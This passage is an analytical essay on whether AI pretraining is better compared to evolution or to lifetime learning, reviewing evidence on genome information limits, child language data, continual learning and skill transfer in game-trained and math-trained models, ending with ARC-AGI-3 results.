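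He thinks AGI could easily have two of these ingredients but probably won't have all three. Developers may use automatic search to choose a few settings, such as the number of network layers, but people will still do most of the design. Or the outer algorithm may keep running while the system works, which is how he thinks people learn.

He expects people to design the learning algorithm partly because of engineering history. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but didn't breed generations of aircraft. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms in AI and the transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

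Byrnes thinks this pattern makes sense because automatic search works best for algorithms that run quickly but are too complicated for people to write. A program that labels photographs, for example, can run thousands of times a second but has to capture many details, such as the shapes and colours of trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, may need weeks on a supercomputer but rest on a few simple principles, such as that something seen once is likely to appear again.

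The length of each trial also limits what a search can discover. If every candidate algorithm had to learn about the world from scratch, as each human brain does, Byrnes expects each trial would take at least weeks or months. If each took three months, a project could run only 40 trials in a row in ten years. If each trial showed only whether a change had helped, the search would gain 40 bits, which is far too little to design a new kind of learning algorithm. Developers could run trials in parallel, but Byrnes expects they would study each result and improve the design themselves.

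Byrnes also expects an automatically designed learner to run slowly. If the learner needed a memory, for example, the search might have to build one out of matrix multiplications, whereas a programmer would use the computer's own memory. He thinks this could make the learner slower by many orders of magnitude. A commenter guessed that the slowdown would be well under a factor of ten, and neither had measured it.

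Developers could avoid starting from scratch if the outer algorithm supplied knowledge as well as the ability to learn. Byrnes thinks that training for one conflicts with training for the other. Suppose training rewards a model for passing a quiz on a biology textbook. The model can pass by reading the book during the test or by already knowing its contents. The more it knows at the start, the less it needs to learn to earn the reward. This conflict didn't arise in evolution because the genome can't hold most of what an adult knows. Byrnes called this argument probably the weakest part of his case, but it also applies most directly to language models.

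### Objections, and Byrnes's current view

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed to GPT-3's in-context learning, which nobody had programmed. Training had produced a way of learning, much as evolution had.

Byrnes answered that in-context learning mostly recombines ideas the model already has. Someone who first sees a hat shaped like a banana understands it immediately because they already know about hats and bananas. Linear algebra is different because each new concept depends on earlier new concepts, and Byrnes thinks nobody can learn it without lasting changes to the connections in their brain. Shah replied that an AI system might store the new concepts in an external memory, and that few people can work through so many concepts that depend on each other without paper.

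Other commenters cited automatic searches that had already found learning rules. In 2021 John Co-Reyes and colleagues ran a search that rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Byrnes estimated that the search contributed at most 104 bits of information to a program with thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also made sure that temporal-difference learning was among the search's options.

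Ngo defended the comparison with evolution, arguing that reinforcement learning shapes the large-scale structure of a network, such as which parts handle vision and language, roughly as evolution shaped the regions of the brain. He also expected that training would eventually shape how a model changes its own parameters during use. But he said he would move away from the comparison if the most useful AI systems turned out to be specialised ones with a lot of built-in knowledge, because training would then look more like how people learn skills during their lives.

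Byrnes still prefers to compare the genome to code. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he argues that the cortex, the large outer part of the brain, learns from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives such as hunger. He therefore rejects the phrase "evolutionary pretraining", which suggests that the cortex has useful abilities from the start. He expects many neuroscientists who model the brain as a learning network to agree, and evolutionary psychologists such as Cosmides, Tooby and Pinker to disagree. The disagreement over which mapping to use is therefore partly a new form of the dispute over specialised abilities.

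He applies the genome-as-code analogy mainly to future AI that learns the way the brain does. He thinks language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human text, a process with no close counterpart in biology. If he is right, neither evolution nor childhood is a reliable guide to what language models can do.

The objections show that Byrnes's dividing line is less sharp than it looked in 2021. People designed the transformer and the algorithm that trains it, but training also produced a way of learning that nobody designed. Finding out whether this learned ability is powerful enough for AGI requires studying AI systems themselves, because comparing them with evolution can't answer that question.

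### What each mapping implies about transfer

If evolution corresponds to training, training tasks differ from later tasks as much as Ngo suggests. But the trained model then corresponds to a newborn, which needs a whole childhood before it can do any job. That is much longer than the weeks or months Ngo allows for further training.

If a lifetime corresponds to training, the trained system is like an adult, who can learn many jobs with only a few months of further practice. The relevant evidence is the step from childhood, school and junior jobs to skilled adult work, where the tasks overlap much more. A developer following this example would expect much of the transfer to be between similar tasks.

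Combined pretraining is the only one of the three that keeps both the large difference in tasks and the short period of further practice. It also fits Ngo's argument best, because his first two steps treat evolution and childhood as a single preparation for work. But it requires pretraining to replace everything that evolution and childhood supplied.

The mappings also affect predictions about speed. Pope's argument about culture in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* depends on distinguishing evolution from learning within a lifetime.

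### How much information the genome can hold

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated how much of the brain's wiring the genome could specify in his 2019 paper *A critique of pure learning*. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four chemical bases, so it carries at most 2 bits:

3 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2 = 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or about 750 megabytes

The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and at least 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between them. Picking out one neuron from 10<sup>11</sup> takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need

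10<sup>14</sup> × 37 = 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits

A full wiring diagram of the brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, even if every letter of the genome described the brain. The genome therefore can't contain such a diagram the way a parameter file contains a trained model.

Byrnes uses similar figures to argue that people learn almost everything they know during their lives. After a reader objected, he added that the number of synapses doesn't show how much information a brain stores. A perfectly regular grid of 100 trillion synapses would store none, because a short rule could describe it. He still thinks his conclusion holds, even with very cautious assumptions.

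Zador drew a different conclusion from the same limit on genome size. He argued that genomes contain compact rules for wiring a brain, and that this compression favours rules that work in many situations. Spiders can hunt from birth and colts can walk within hours, so a small genome can produce complex behaviour with very little learning. In 2024 he and his colleagues tested the idea by training a small "genomic" network to generate the connections of a much larger artificial network. The larger network performed well on some tasks before it had any training of its own.

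The genome's limited size is therefore strong evidence against the simplest version of the view that evolution corresponds to training, in which the brain starts life with its parameters already set. It is weaker evidence that people start with a blank slate, because 750 megabytes is tiny compared with a brain but large compared with a training program. Karpathy's nanoGPT, a simple program for training language models, has about 600 lines of code, although it relies on much larger software libraries. The genome has room for a learning algorithm and a great deal of guidance on what to learn.

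### How much data children and models need

If the training run corresponds to a lifetime, we can compare the amounts of data directly. In 2017 Jill Gilkerson and colleagues reported that young American children heard about 12,300 words a day from adults. At that rate, a child would hear

12,300 × 365 × 13 ≈ 58 million words

by the age of 13. Other estimates are higher, but usually below 100 million.

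Many AI companies no longer publish the size of their training data, but Alibaba reported in 2025 that it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, this is about 27 trillion words. A child who heard 12,300 words a day would need about six million years to hear that many.

Part of the difference is that models learn much more than children do. Qwen3's data covered 119 languages and dialects, as well as computer code and technical subjects. Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through the eyes, about 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models of the time. Much of this visual data is repetitive, because what a child sees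 is nearly identical from one moment to the next. Children who are born blind still learn to speak and reason well.

The BabyLM Challenge tests how much models can learn from a number of words closer to what a child encounters. Alex Warstadt and colleagues launched the competition in 2023, with separate tracks for models trained on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. The training text includes children's books, conversations and film subtitles. The models start from random parameters, so they have no equivalent of an evolved talent for language.

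The winning models in 2023, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, did better on some tests than models trained on trillions of words. In one of these tests, a model has to choose between a grammatical sentence and a very similar ungrammatical one. Many other teams presented the text in a more childlike order, from simple to difficult, but this rarely helped much. In 2024 the best entry combined two common training methods, predicting the next word and filling in missing words. The organisers found that entries using more computation tended to do better. None of the entries that learned from both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline models.

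These results suggest that a learner can pick up much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, without evolved knowledge of language. They don't show that it can learn everything else a child knows, and even the best entries in 2024 scored only slightly above chance on a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world. The winning models of 2023 had gone through the same text hundreds of times, whereas a child hears most conversations only once. In 2025 the organisers limited entries to ten passes through the text, which makes the comparison with children fairer.

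A model could learn from data much less efficiently than a person and still transfer what it learned to new jobs. A developer with plenty of text can pretrain an inefficient learner, but the inefficiency matters when the model moves to a job with little data, where it may need far more practice than a person does. BabyLM doesn't measure how much practice a pretrained model needs to learn a new job.

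### Learning during use

Continual learning is another difference between people and current models. Byrnes argued in 2021 that people keep changing their own "inner algorithm" even while they solve a problem, so they can use what they work out in the first five minutes during the next five. Without such changes, he wrote, a person would be like an amnesiac. A language model can normally rely only on its input and its own notes.

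Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, illustrated the lack of continual learning in a June 2025 blog post by imagining a saxophone teacher whose students each get only one attempt. After each mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes better instructions for the next one. No instructions would be good enough for a beginner to play well. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel considered the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the problem might be easier to solve than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

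Byrnes doubts that notes will be enough. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he proposes removing linear algebra and everything that builds on it from a model's training text, then giving the trained model linear algebra textbooks as part of its input. He predicts that the model would fail on difficult questions that the books don't directly answer, however long it was allowed to think.

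Byrnes bases this on how a transformer works. To choose each new token, it passes its input through a fixed number of layers, such as the 96 in GPT-3. Each layer can use only the results of earlier ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning can follow one another. The model then adds the new token to its input and processes it with the same parameters to choose the next one. When a person studies the textbook for several weeks, their brain changes as they go, and sentences that once meant nothing become easy to read. According to Byrnes, the model has to make sense of the whole subject again for every token.

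One commenter replied that a model can write down what it has worked out and read it back, so its later steps can start from a clear explanation instead of the original textbook. Byrnes answered that the notes only make a longer textbook, and that no textbook could teach such a subject within one pass through the layers. The commenter thought reinforcement learning might teach models to write notes that suit them unusually well. He also argued that a model may not need many new concepts to automate AI research, since pretraining already gives it so much knowledge.

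Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. As evidence, he cites models' difficulties with large, unusual programs unlike anything on the internet, but these difficulties could also come from poor memory tools or too little practice with such programs. His prediction is useful because it is clear enough to test, though removing every trace of linear algebra from modern text would be hard.

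Less ambitious methods may be enough for many jobs. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that written memories and longer inputs will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. In February 2026, Sakana AI published a method that turns a document into a small set of changes to a model's parameters. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, because he doubts that it lets a model build new concepts on top of other new ones. Bookkeeping rarely requires inventing concepts, so notes about a company's suppliers and past mistakes may help a model a lot. A model working as a chief executive may need more than notes to understand a new kind of market.

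### What Karpathy, Sutton and Sutskever think

In late 2025 Patel interviewed three AI researchers who gave different answers about what pretraining corresponds to. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it "crappy evolution". He thinks it gives a model a useful starting point, as evolution does for an animal, but by a very different method. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth, so much of its ability must be innate. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they have models imitate text from the internet instead. Karpathy says this produces something more like a ghost than an animal.

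He also distinguishes the knowledge that models gain in pretraining from the general methods they develop for solving problems and learning in context. He suspects that models rely too heavily on the knowledge, and would like to remove much of it while keeping the methods. This resembles Byrnes's concern about the biology quiz, where knowing the answers removes the reason to learn.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, rejects the comparison more completely. He argues that animals learn by acting and observing what happens, and that imitation plays little part even in childhood. Language models learn to predict what a person would write, which Sutton thinks gives them no goal in the outside world and no way to discover from experience that they were wrong. He would prefer a system that learns continually from its own actions, without a separate training stage.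 His account probably understates how much people learn from instruction, since children can't rediscover arithmetic or accounting. Most leading language models now also go through reinforcement learning, although usually on tasks that developers have chosen.

Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, takes a position between these two. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Patel asked him whether pretraining is more like the first 15 or so years of life or three billion years of evolution. Sutskever saw some similarity to both, but did not think pretraining has a true human counterpart. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but understands it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

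Sutskever suggests that emotions may be something that evolution provided and pretraining lacks. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Emotions may work like what AI researchers call a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know something went wrong. Sutskever thinks emotions still guide people fairly well in the modern world because they are simple, although hunger misleads people when food is abundant. If he is right, part of what makes people adaptable is a small set of innate signals, which a genome could easily hold.

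In an interview with Patel, Sutskever compares current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Both men expect the second student to have the better career, because that student's talent extends beyond the competition. The comparison is only an intuition, but it shows why a high score after enormous practice is weak evidence of general ability. According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever clarified after the interview that larger models would keep improving but that "something important" would still be missing.

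In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and learning within a lifetime, and in-context learning somewhere between people's long-term and short-term learning. This fits the evidence better than equating pretraining with either evolution or lifetime learning, because models start from random parameters and so need to acquire things that people inherit. But it makes the analogy less useful for forecasting, because we can't use human history to estimate how much further training a model will need for a new job.

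### Does fast learning in new fields rule out evolved knowledge?

Later in the interview, Sutskever considered why people learn from so little data. He suggested that people may be good at seeing and moving because evolution prepared their ancestors for these tasks over hundreds of millions of years. But programming is less than a century old, too recent for evolution to have prepared people for it, and they still learn it from far fewer examples than models do. He concluded that people probably have a better general way of learning, in addition to their evolved knowledge.

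The argument rules out evolved knowledge of programming itself, but it is weaker against evolved abilities that programming happens to use. Reading, for example, reuses circuits for recognising objects. In 2020 Anna Ivanova and colleagues scanned people's brains as they read computer code and found activity mainly in a network that handles many kinds of demanding tasks, with much less in language areas. This supports Sutskever's suggestion that the advantage is general. But evolution shaped this network too, so the result doesn't show whether the advantage comes from a better way of learning or from useful innate structure.

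Another possible explanation is that beginners have usually had years of practice at following instructions, planning and arithmetic before their first programming lesson. This can't explain the whole difference, because a model has also learned from a great deal of other material. But it may still matter that children act on the world and see the results, while a model in pretraining is only trained on text about them.

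People designed programming languages, like numerals, to suit themselves, but many beginners still find programming hard. Christopher Watson and Frederick Li found in 2014 that, on average, about a third of students failed introductory programming courses across 15 countries. Professional programmers are the people who learned successfully, so judging by their speed would overestimate how quickly a typical person learns.

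The comparison also depends on how learning is measured. A current model can often use an unfamiliar software library after reading its instructions once, faster than any person could. The fairest test would give people and models the same new programming language, unlike any existing one, and compare how much practice each needs to write large, reliable programs. If people needed much less practice even after both had learned several other languages, Sutskever's explanation would be more convincing.

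## How well do AI systems do on tasks unlike their training?

According to the last two steps of Ngo's argument, an AI system could transfer skills from data-rich tasks to data-poor ones. Researchers can test this with a control that is impossible with children. They take two copies of the same system, train only one of them on a first task, and compare both on a second. The comparison tests Ngo's argument only if the two tasks are very different and pretraining hadn't already taught the system the second one.

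### Agents trained in simulated worlds

Ngo proposed training an agent to follow instructions in a simulated world and then moving it to real work. DeepMind has worked on the first step for several years. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), a DeepMind paper, introduced XLand, a 3D world in which a program generates the terrain and the rules of the games. Agents trained there by reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations. DeepMind then tested them on games it had kept out of training. They failed completely on only a small percentage of these, which people couldn't solve either.

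A later DeepMind agent, AdA, trained in an expanded version of XLand. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares it with human players on 30 new hand-written tasks. Both could try each task several times, and both scored higher with more attempts. On most tasks, AdA improved at least as quickly as the people did. This is good evidence that training reduced the practice AdA needed on new tasks, but those tasks were set in the same kind of world as its training, so the transfer was near.

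DeepMind's SIMA 2 is a version of Google's language model Gemini that plays commercial video games by viewing the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. The team trained it in three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, *SIMA 2*, 2025). Most of the data came from people playing these games, with written instructions attached, and the team then used reinforcement learning. They tested SIMA 2 in two games kept out of this training: ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village, and Minecraft.

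SIMA 2 beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, by more than 10 percentage points in both ASKA and Minecraft. In Minecraft it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 could only harvest dirt and fight spiders. The two games differ from the training games in their appearance, menus and rules, but they also ask the player to gather materials, make tools and fight. The team also tested SIMA 2 in less familiar settings. With a person giving instructions along the way, it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans a planet with a suction device. It also found its way around photorealistic scenes generated by another AI system. The team gives only examples for these settings, not success rates.

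SIMA 1 is a poor control because it didn't include a Gemini model. A better control would be Gemini without any game training, playing ASKA and Minecraft. The team ran ordinary Gemini models in the ten training environments, where the small model that SIMA 2 builds on succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Pro model 7.0%. Reading about games had therefore taught Gemini very little about playing them with a keyboard and mouse. But these results don't show how much of SIMA 2's success in the two new games came from the training games and how much from Gemini's general knowledge. ASKA is the better test of this because it became available only in June 2024, whereas the internet is full of material about Minecraft.

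The SIMA Team also recruited people who had played video games but not Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts at a sample of the tasks, they succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. The team concludes that SIMA 2's first attempts are approaching a person's, although people often failed because they ran out of time and SIMA 2 because it explored badly. The team could compare only first attempts because people worked out a new game within two or three tasks and were no longer beginners. SIMA 2 can also improve in ASKA, using tasks that Gemini sets and scores, but this takes repeated rounds of training. Ngo's argument depends on how quickly a learner improves at a new job, and people appear to be well ahead on this.

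*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) describes an agent that learns a new game without any change to its parameters. After training on Minesweeper, it improved with practice at FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a frozen lake without falling through a hole. An agent trained on FrozenLake likewise improved at Minesweeper. Because the parameters were fixed, the improvement had to come from information the agent carried from one attempt to the next. Establishing transfer between the games would also require showing that the agent learned FrozenLake faster than a copy that had never trained on Minesweeper.

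Training on games didn't make SIMA 2 better at anything else the team measured. Compared with the original Gemini model, its score fell by 8.4% on a coding test, 15.4% on competition mathematics and 19.5% on graduate-level science questions. The team calls this a minor regression and had mixed ordinary pretraining data into the game data to limit it. Still, these figures don't support the idea that general reasoning grows out of acting in simulated worlds. DeepMind tested all three systems in virtual worlds but none on paid work, so the second half of Ngo's proposal remains untested. *SIMA 2* mentions controlling a real robot only as a future possibility.

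### Language models trained on games

Other researchers have trained language models on games, hoping to improve their reasoning in general. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used three simple games: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker. Each model played against a copy of itself, so its opponent improved as it did. The training included no mathematics problems. They then tested the models on eight sets of questions, six in mathematics and two covering science and other academic subjects. They also trained copies of the models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

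| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Tic-tac-toe looks very unlike competition mathematics, so a gain of 10.5 points is surprising. However, only base models made large gains. These models have been pretrained but haven't yet learned to follow instructions reliably, so they may be able to solve a problem but still ramble, stop early or leave out the final answer. The last two models in the table, which other developers had already trained to follow instructions or to reason, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

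Liu and colleagues also tested the models on Pig, a dice game that was not part of the training. The base model won 0.2% of its games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash before training and 97.6% after training on tic-tac-toe alone. An ordinary instruction-tuned model, with no training on these games, also won 97.6%. Tic-tac-toe can't have taught the model that much about dice, so the base model probably had trouble producing legal moves, which almost any training that made it play properly would have fixed.

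Liu and colleagues propose that the models learned three habits of reasoning from the games and then used them in mathematics. They used another language model to look for these habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. They calculated expected values (averages weighted by probability) in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. Mathematics scores rose over the same period. The same habits appear in both places, but the games may not be their source, since pretraining text contains plenty of mathematics worked out case by case.

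In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text and could already follow instructions. They trained it on two visual games. In Snake, it steered a snake towards apples on a 10 × 10 board while avoiding a rival. In Rotation, it was shown two pictures of an object and had to determine whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. After training, its average score rose from 47.7% to 50.6% on mathematics questions with pictures, and from 44.8% to 57.1% on geometry. The biggest gain, from 54.9% to 81.7%, was on arithmetic questions about scenes made of 3D shapes.

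Xie and colleagues checked whether any training would have had this effect. When they rewarded the model for matching randomly chosen moves in Snake, it scored 47.5% on mathematics and 55.4% on the 3D scenes, about the same as before training. Training it to imitate good Snake moves reduced its mathematics score to 38.0%. So the model learned something useful from being rewarded for good play.

But the training did include some mathematics, because the prompts for Snake gave hints on how to reason, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating Manhattan distances, which count the steps along a grid. Training on Snake alone raised the mathematics score from 47.7% to 49.4% with these hints, but only to 48.0% without them. The model trained without hints still scored 80.4% on 3D scenes, keeping almost all of the gain. Training on these games therefore helped a great deal with questions about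 objects in space but very little with mathematics as a whole. The smaller differences fit the same pattern, with Snake helping most with coordinates and Rotation with angles and lengths. These results are consistent with Woodworth and Thorndike's view that practice on one task improves another through identical elements in both.

The same model's total score on seven Atari games it had never practised rose from 1,253 to 2,251. Ms. Pacman accounts for 700 of the extra 998 points because its scores are much larger than those of the other games. The model did better in five games and no better in Pong, and its Breakout score fell from 9 to 0.

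### Language models trained on mathematics

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the final answer. If what a model learns from mathematics carries over to other subjects, developers might not need training data for each of them. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first examined more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics. Most had improved little in other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning did consistently better in those subjects than models trained to imitate written solutions, but the models also differed in size, design and training data.

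Huan and colleagues trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems to isolate the effect of the training method. One copy was rewarded for each correct final answer, while another learned to imitate full solutions written by a larger model. The table gives some of their scores, in per cent.

| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
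| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Both methods taught the model mathematics, but only reinforcement learning also improved its programming, and imitation made it much worse at following instructions. Some of these changes probably have little to do with reasoning. HaluEval consists mostly of yes-or-no questions, so a score of 2.3% is far below guessing and suggests that the model wasn't answering in the required form. Both methods improved planning hugely and about equally, perhaps because the base model could already work out answers but failed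 to present them. The gain in programming is more convincing, because the base model could already write working programs.

Huan and colleagues also proposed a "transferability index", which divides the average relative gain in other subjects by the average relative gain in mathematics:

index = 100 × (average gain in other subjects) / (average gain in mathematics)

A positive index counts as transfer, but the index can be misleading when the starting score is low. A third copy of the model, which imitated shorter solutions, had an index of 741.5 for other kinds of reasoning even though it did worse than the base model in programming and on medical questions. Nearly all of its average gain came from the planning test, where its score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, a relative gain of about 550%.

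The training method may matter so much because reinforcement learning mostly improves how a model uses abilities it already has, while imitation overwrites some of them. Consistent with this, Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity and word choice much less than imitation did. Its changes in word choice were concentrated in words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "But" and "So". Imitation altered many other words, including ones irrelevant to the task.

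The effect of training also depends on the subject. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained base models on each of six kinds of problem separately and then tested every model on all six. They used 3,000 examples of each:

- mathematics
- programming
- science
- logic puzzles
- simulation, meaning working out what a program will produce without running it
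- questions about tables of data

The model improved at mathematics, programming and science even when it was trained on something else. It improved substantially at logic, simulation and tables only when it had practised that same kind of problem. Training on programming helped little with simulation, although both deal with computer code. Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from pretraining, which contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science and much less of the other three. On this view, practice in one subject can bring out skills in another only if the model already acquired them in pretraining.

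Training in other subjects helped with easy programming exercises but much less with hard ones. A model that Cheng and colleagues trained on only the harder mathematics problems scored 21.7% on a mathematics olympiad qualifier, compared with 15.8% for a model trained on the full mixture. But it scored 73.1% on a set of simple programming exercises, compared with 82.3% for the full-mixture model. More training on demanding problems can therefore make a system more specialised, the opposite of what the generalisation-based approach needs.

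Of the six subjects, tables are the closest to office work. Cheng and colleagues also trained larger models on a mix of all six subjects, including two collections of questions about tables. On one of these collections, their smaller model scored 74.2%, while three models trained mainly on mathematics or science scored between 50% and 54%. On questions about companies' financial reports, which were not in its training, it scored 34.7%, and the same three models scored between 34% and 38%. Its training on one set of tables apparently didn't help it with another, even though they look similar.

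Most of these results come from small models in one family, Alibaba's Qwen, so more studies of this design would help. *Block-R1* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion language models, which fill in a whole stretch of text over several passes instead of writing one token at a time. It trains a model on one subject at a time and tests it on 13 benchmarks, from mathematics and programming to logic puzzles. Researchers had mostly trained and tested such models with their own procedures, which made their findings hard to compare.

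### Is the skill new?

If a model gets better at mathematics after playing games, it may have learned something new from the games, or it may have become more likely to use what it learned in pretraining. Only the first would show that training on one task can produce a skill for a very different one.

A common way to tell these apart is to give the model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and measure pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If the untrained model sometimes finds the answer given enough attempts, it already had the ability, and training only made success more reliable. If the trained model solves problems that the untrained one never solves, it has probably learned something new.

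Training can improve ordinary scores without adding any ability. In an invented example, an untrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt. After training, it has an 80% chance on 60 of them and no chance on the other 40.

| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% |
| 64 attempts | 1 − 0.95<sup>64</sup> ≈ 96% | about 60% |

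The trained model looks almost ten times better than the untrained model when each gets one attempt per problem, but it solves far fewer problems when each gets 64. This is because training made it rely on methods that work for some problems and abandon ones that occasionally worked for the rest. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning doesn't improve pass@*k*, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts, when *k* is large. They concluded that it adds no fundamentally new reasoning ability.

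Cheng and colleagues found that the benefit of training depends on the task and the model. On the olympiad qualifier, their smaller model beat its untrained version when given a few attempts, but not when given 64. Their larger model stayed ahead throughout. On Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, both trained models could solve problems that the untrained ones could not. Zebra puzzles are probably rarer than mathematics in pretraining text, so the models had more left to learn.

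But Cheng and colleagues had trained both models on Zebra puzzles, so their clearest example of a new skill came from direct practice, as in the task-based approach. Pretraining had probably supplied the skills that improved through practice on other subjects. Neither result shows a model acquiring a new skill by practicing a dissimilar task, which Ngo's argument requires.

Pass@*k* isn't conclusive. Cheng and colleagues could change the results by adjusting how much randomness the model used in choosing its words. With enough attempts, a model can also guess a short answer by luck. Failure may only mean that *k* was too small, since a model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost certainly fail 1,000 times in a row.

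Several studies in 2025 found that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers, although other families of models improved much less. Such rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the models must already have had the ability. The controls in the game experiments are therefore important. In *Play to Generalize*, the model that received random rewards barely improved, and in *SPIRAL*, the model collapsed when it trained against an opponent that moved at random, so good play does matter. But even a reward that carries information may help mainly by strengthening habits the model picked up in pretraining, such as checking each case.

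### ARC-AGI-3

A test made of entirely unfamiliar tasks avoids some of these problems. François Chollet, who debated Yudkowsky about general intelligence in 2017, designed the ARC-AGI tests for this purpose. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of games on a grid of coloured squares. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, explains that nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by pressing keys or clicking on squares and seeing what happens. The games contain no words, numbers or pictures of familiar objects, and rely only on ideas that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and that some things move with a purpose.

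The foundation also tried to make the games unlike one another. Ngo left open when two tasks count as different, and the foundation's method gives a practical answer. If a program that plays two games is less than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games probably share too much to count as different. The foundation published 25 easier games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones private, half of them for testing companies' models. The private games involve many mechanics that don't appear in the public ones.

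Scores depend on how many actions a player needs, including the ones spent exploring. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI system needs *a*, the system's score for the level is

(*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

with *h*/*a* capped at 1.15. A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores (10/100)<sup>2</sup>, or 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. This comes closer to measuring how fast a system learns than a test of first answers does.

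When the foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and AI systems could solve almost nothing. The best AI score, after a revision in April, was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A system that finished only the easy first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as a person, would have scored 6.7%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the games that at least two of them finished. Not everyone could solve every game, and the human standard for each level comes only from the people who completed it.

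AI systems then improved very quickly. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported 62.7% for Astra on the foundation's standard setup, which is the same for every company's model. A system could get this score by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human standard, since (1/1.26)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.63, or by playing more efficiently but leaving some of the later levels unfinished.

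On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a different setup. A model normally needs software, called a harness, to show it the game, pass on its moves and decide how much of the earlier play it can still see. For the 99.9% score, the harness had features that OpenAI had designed to manage the record of earlier play. The 37-point difference is therefore not progress over time, and the foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other models.

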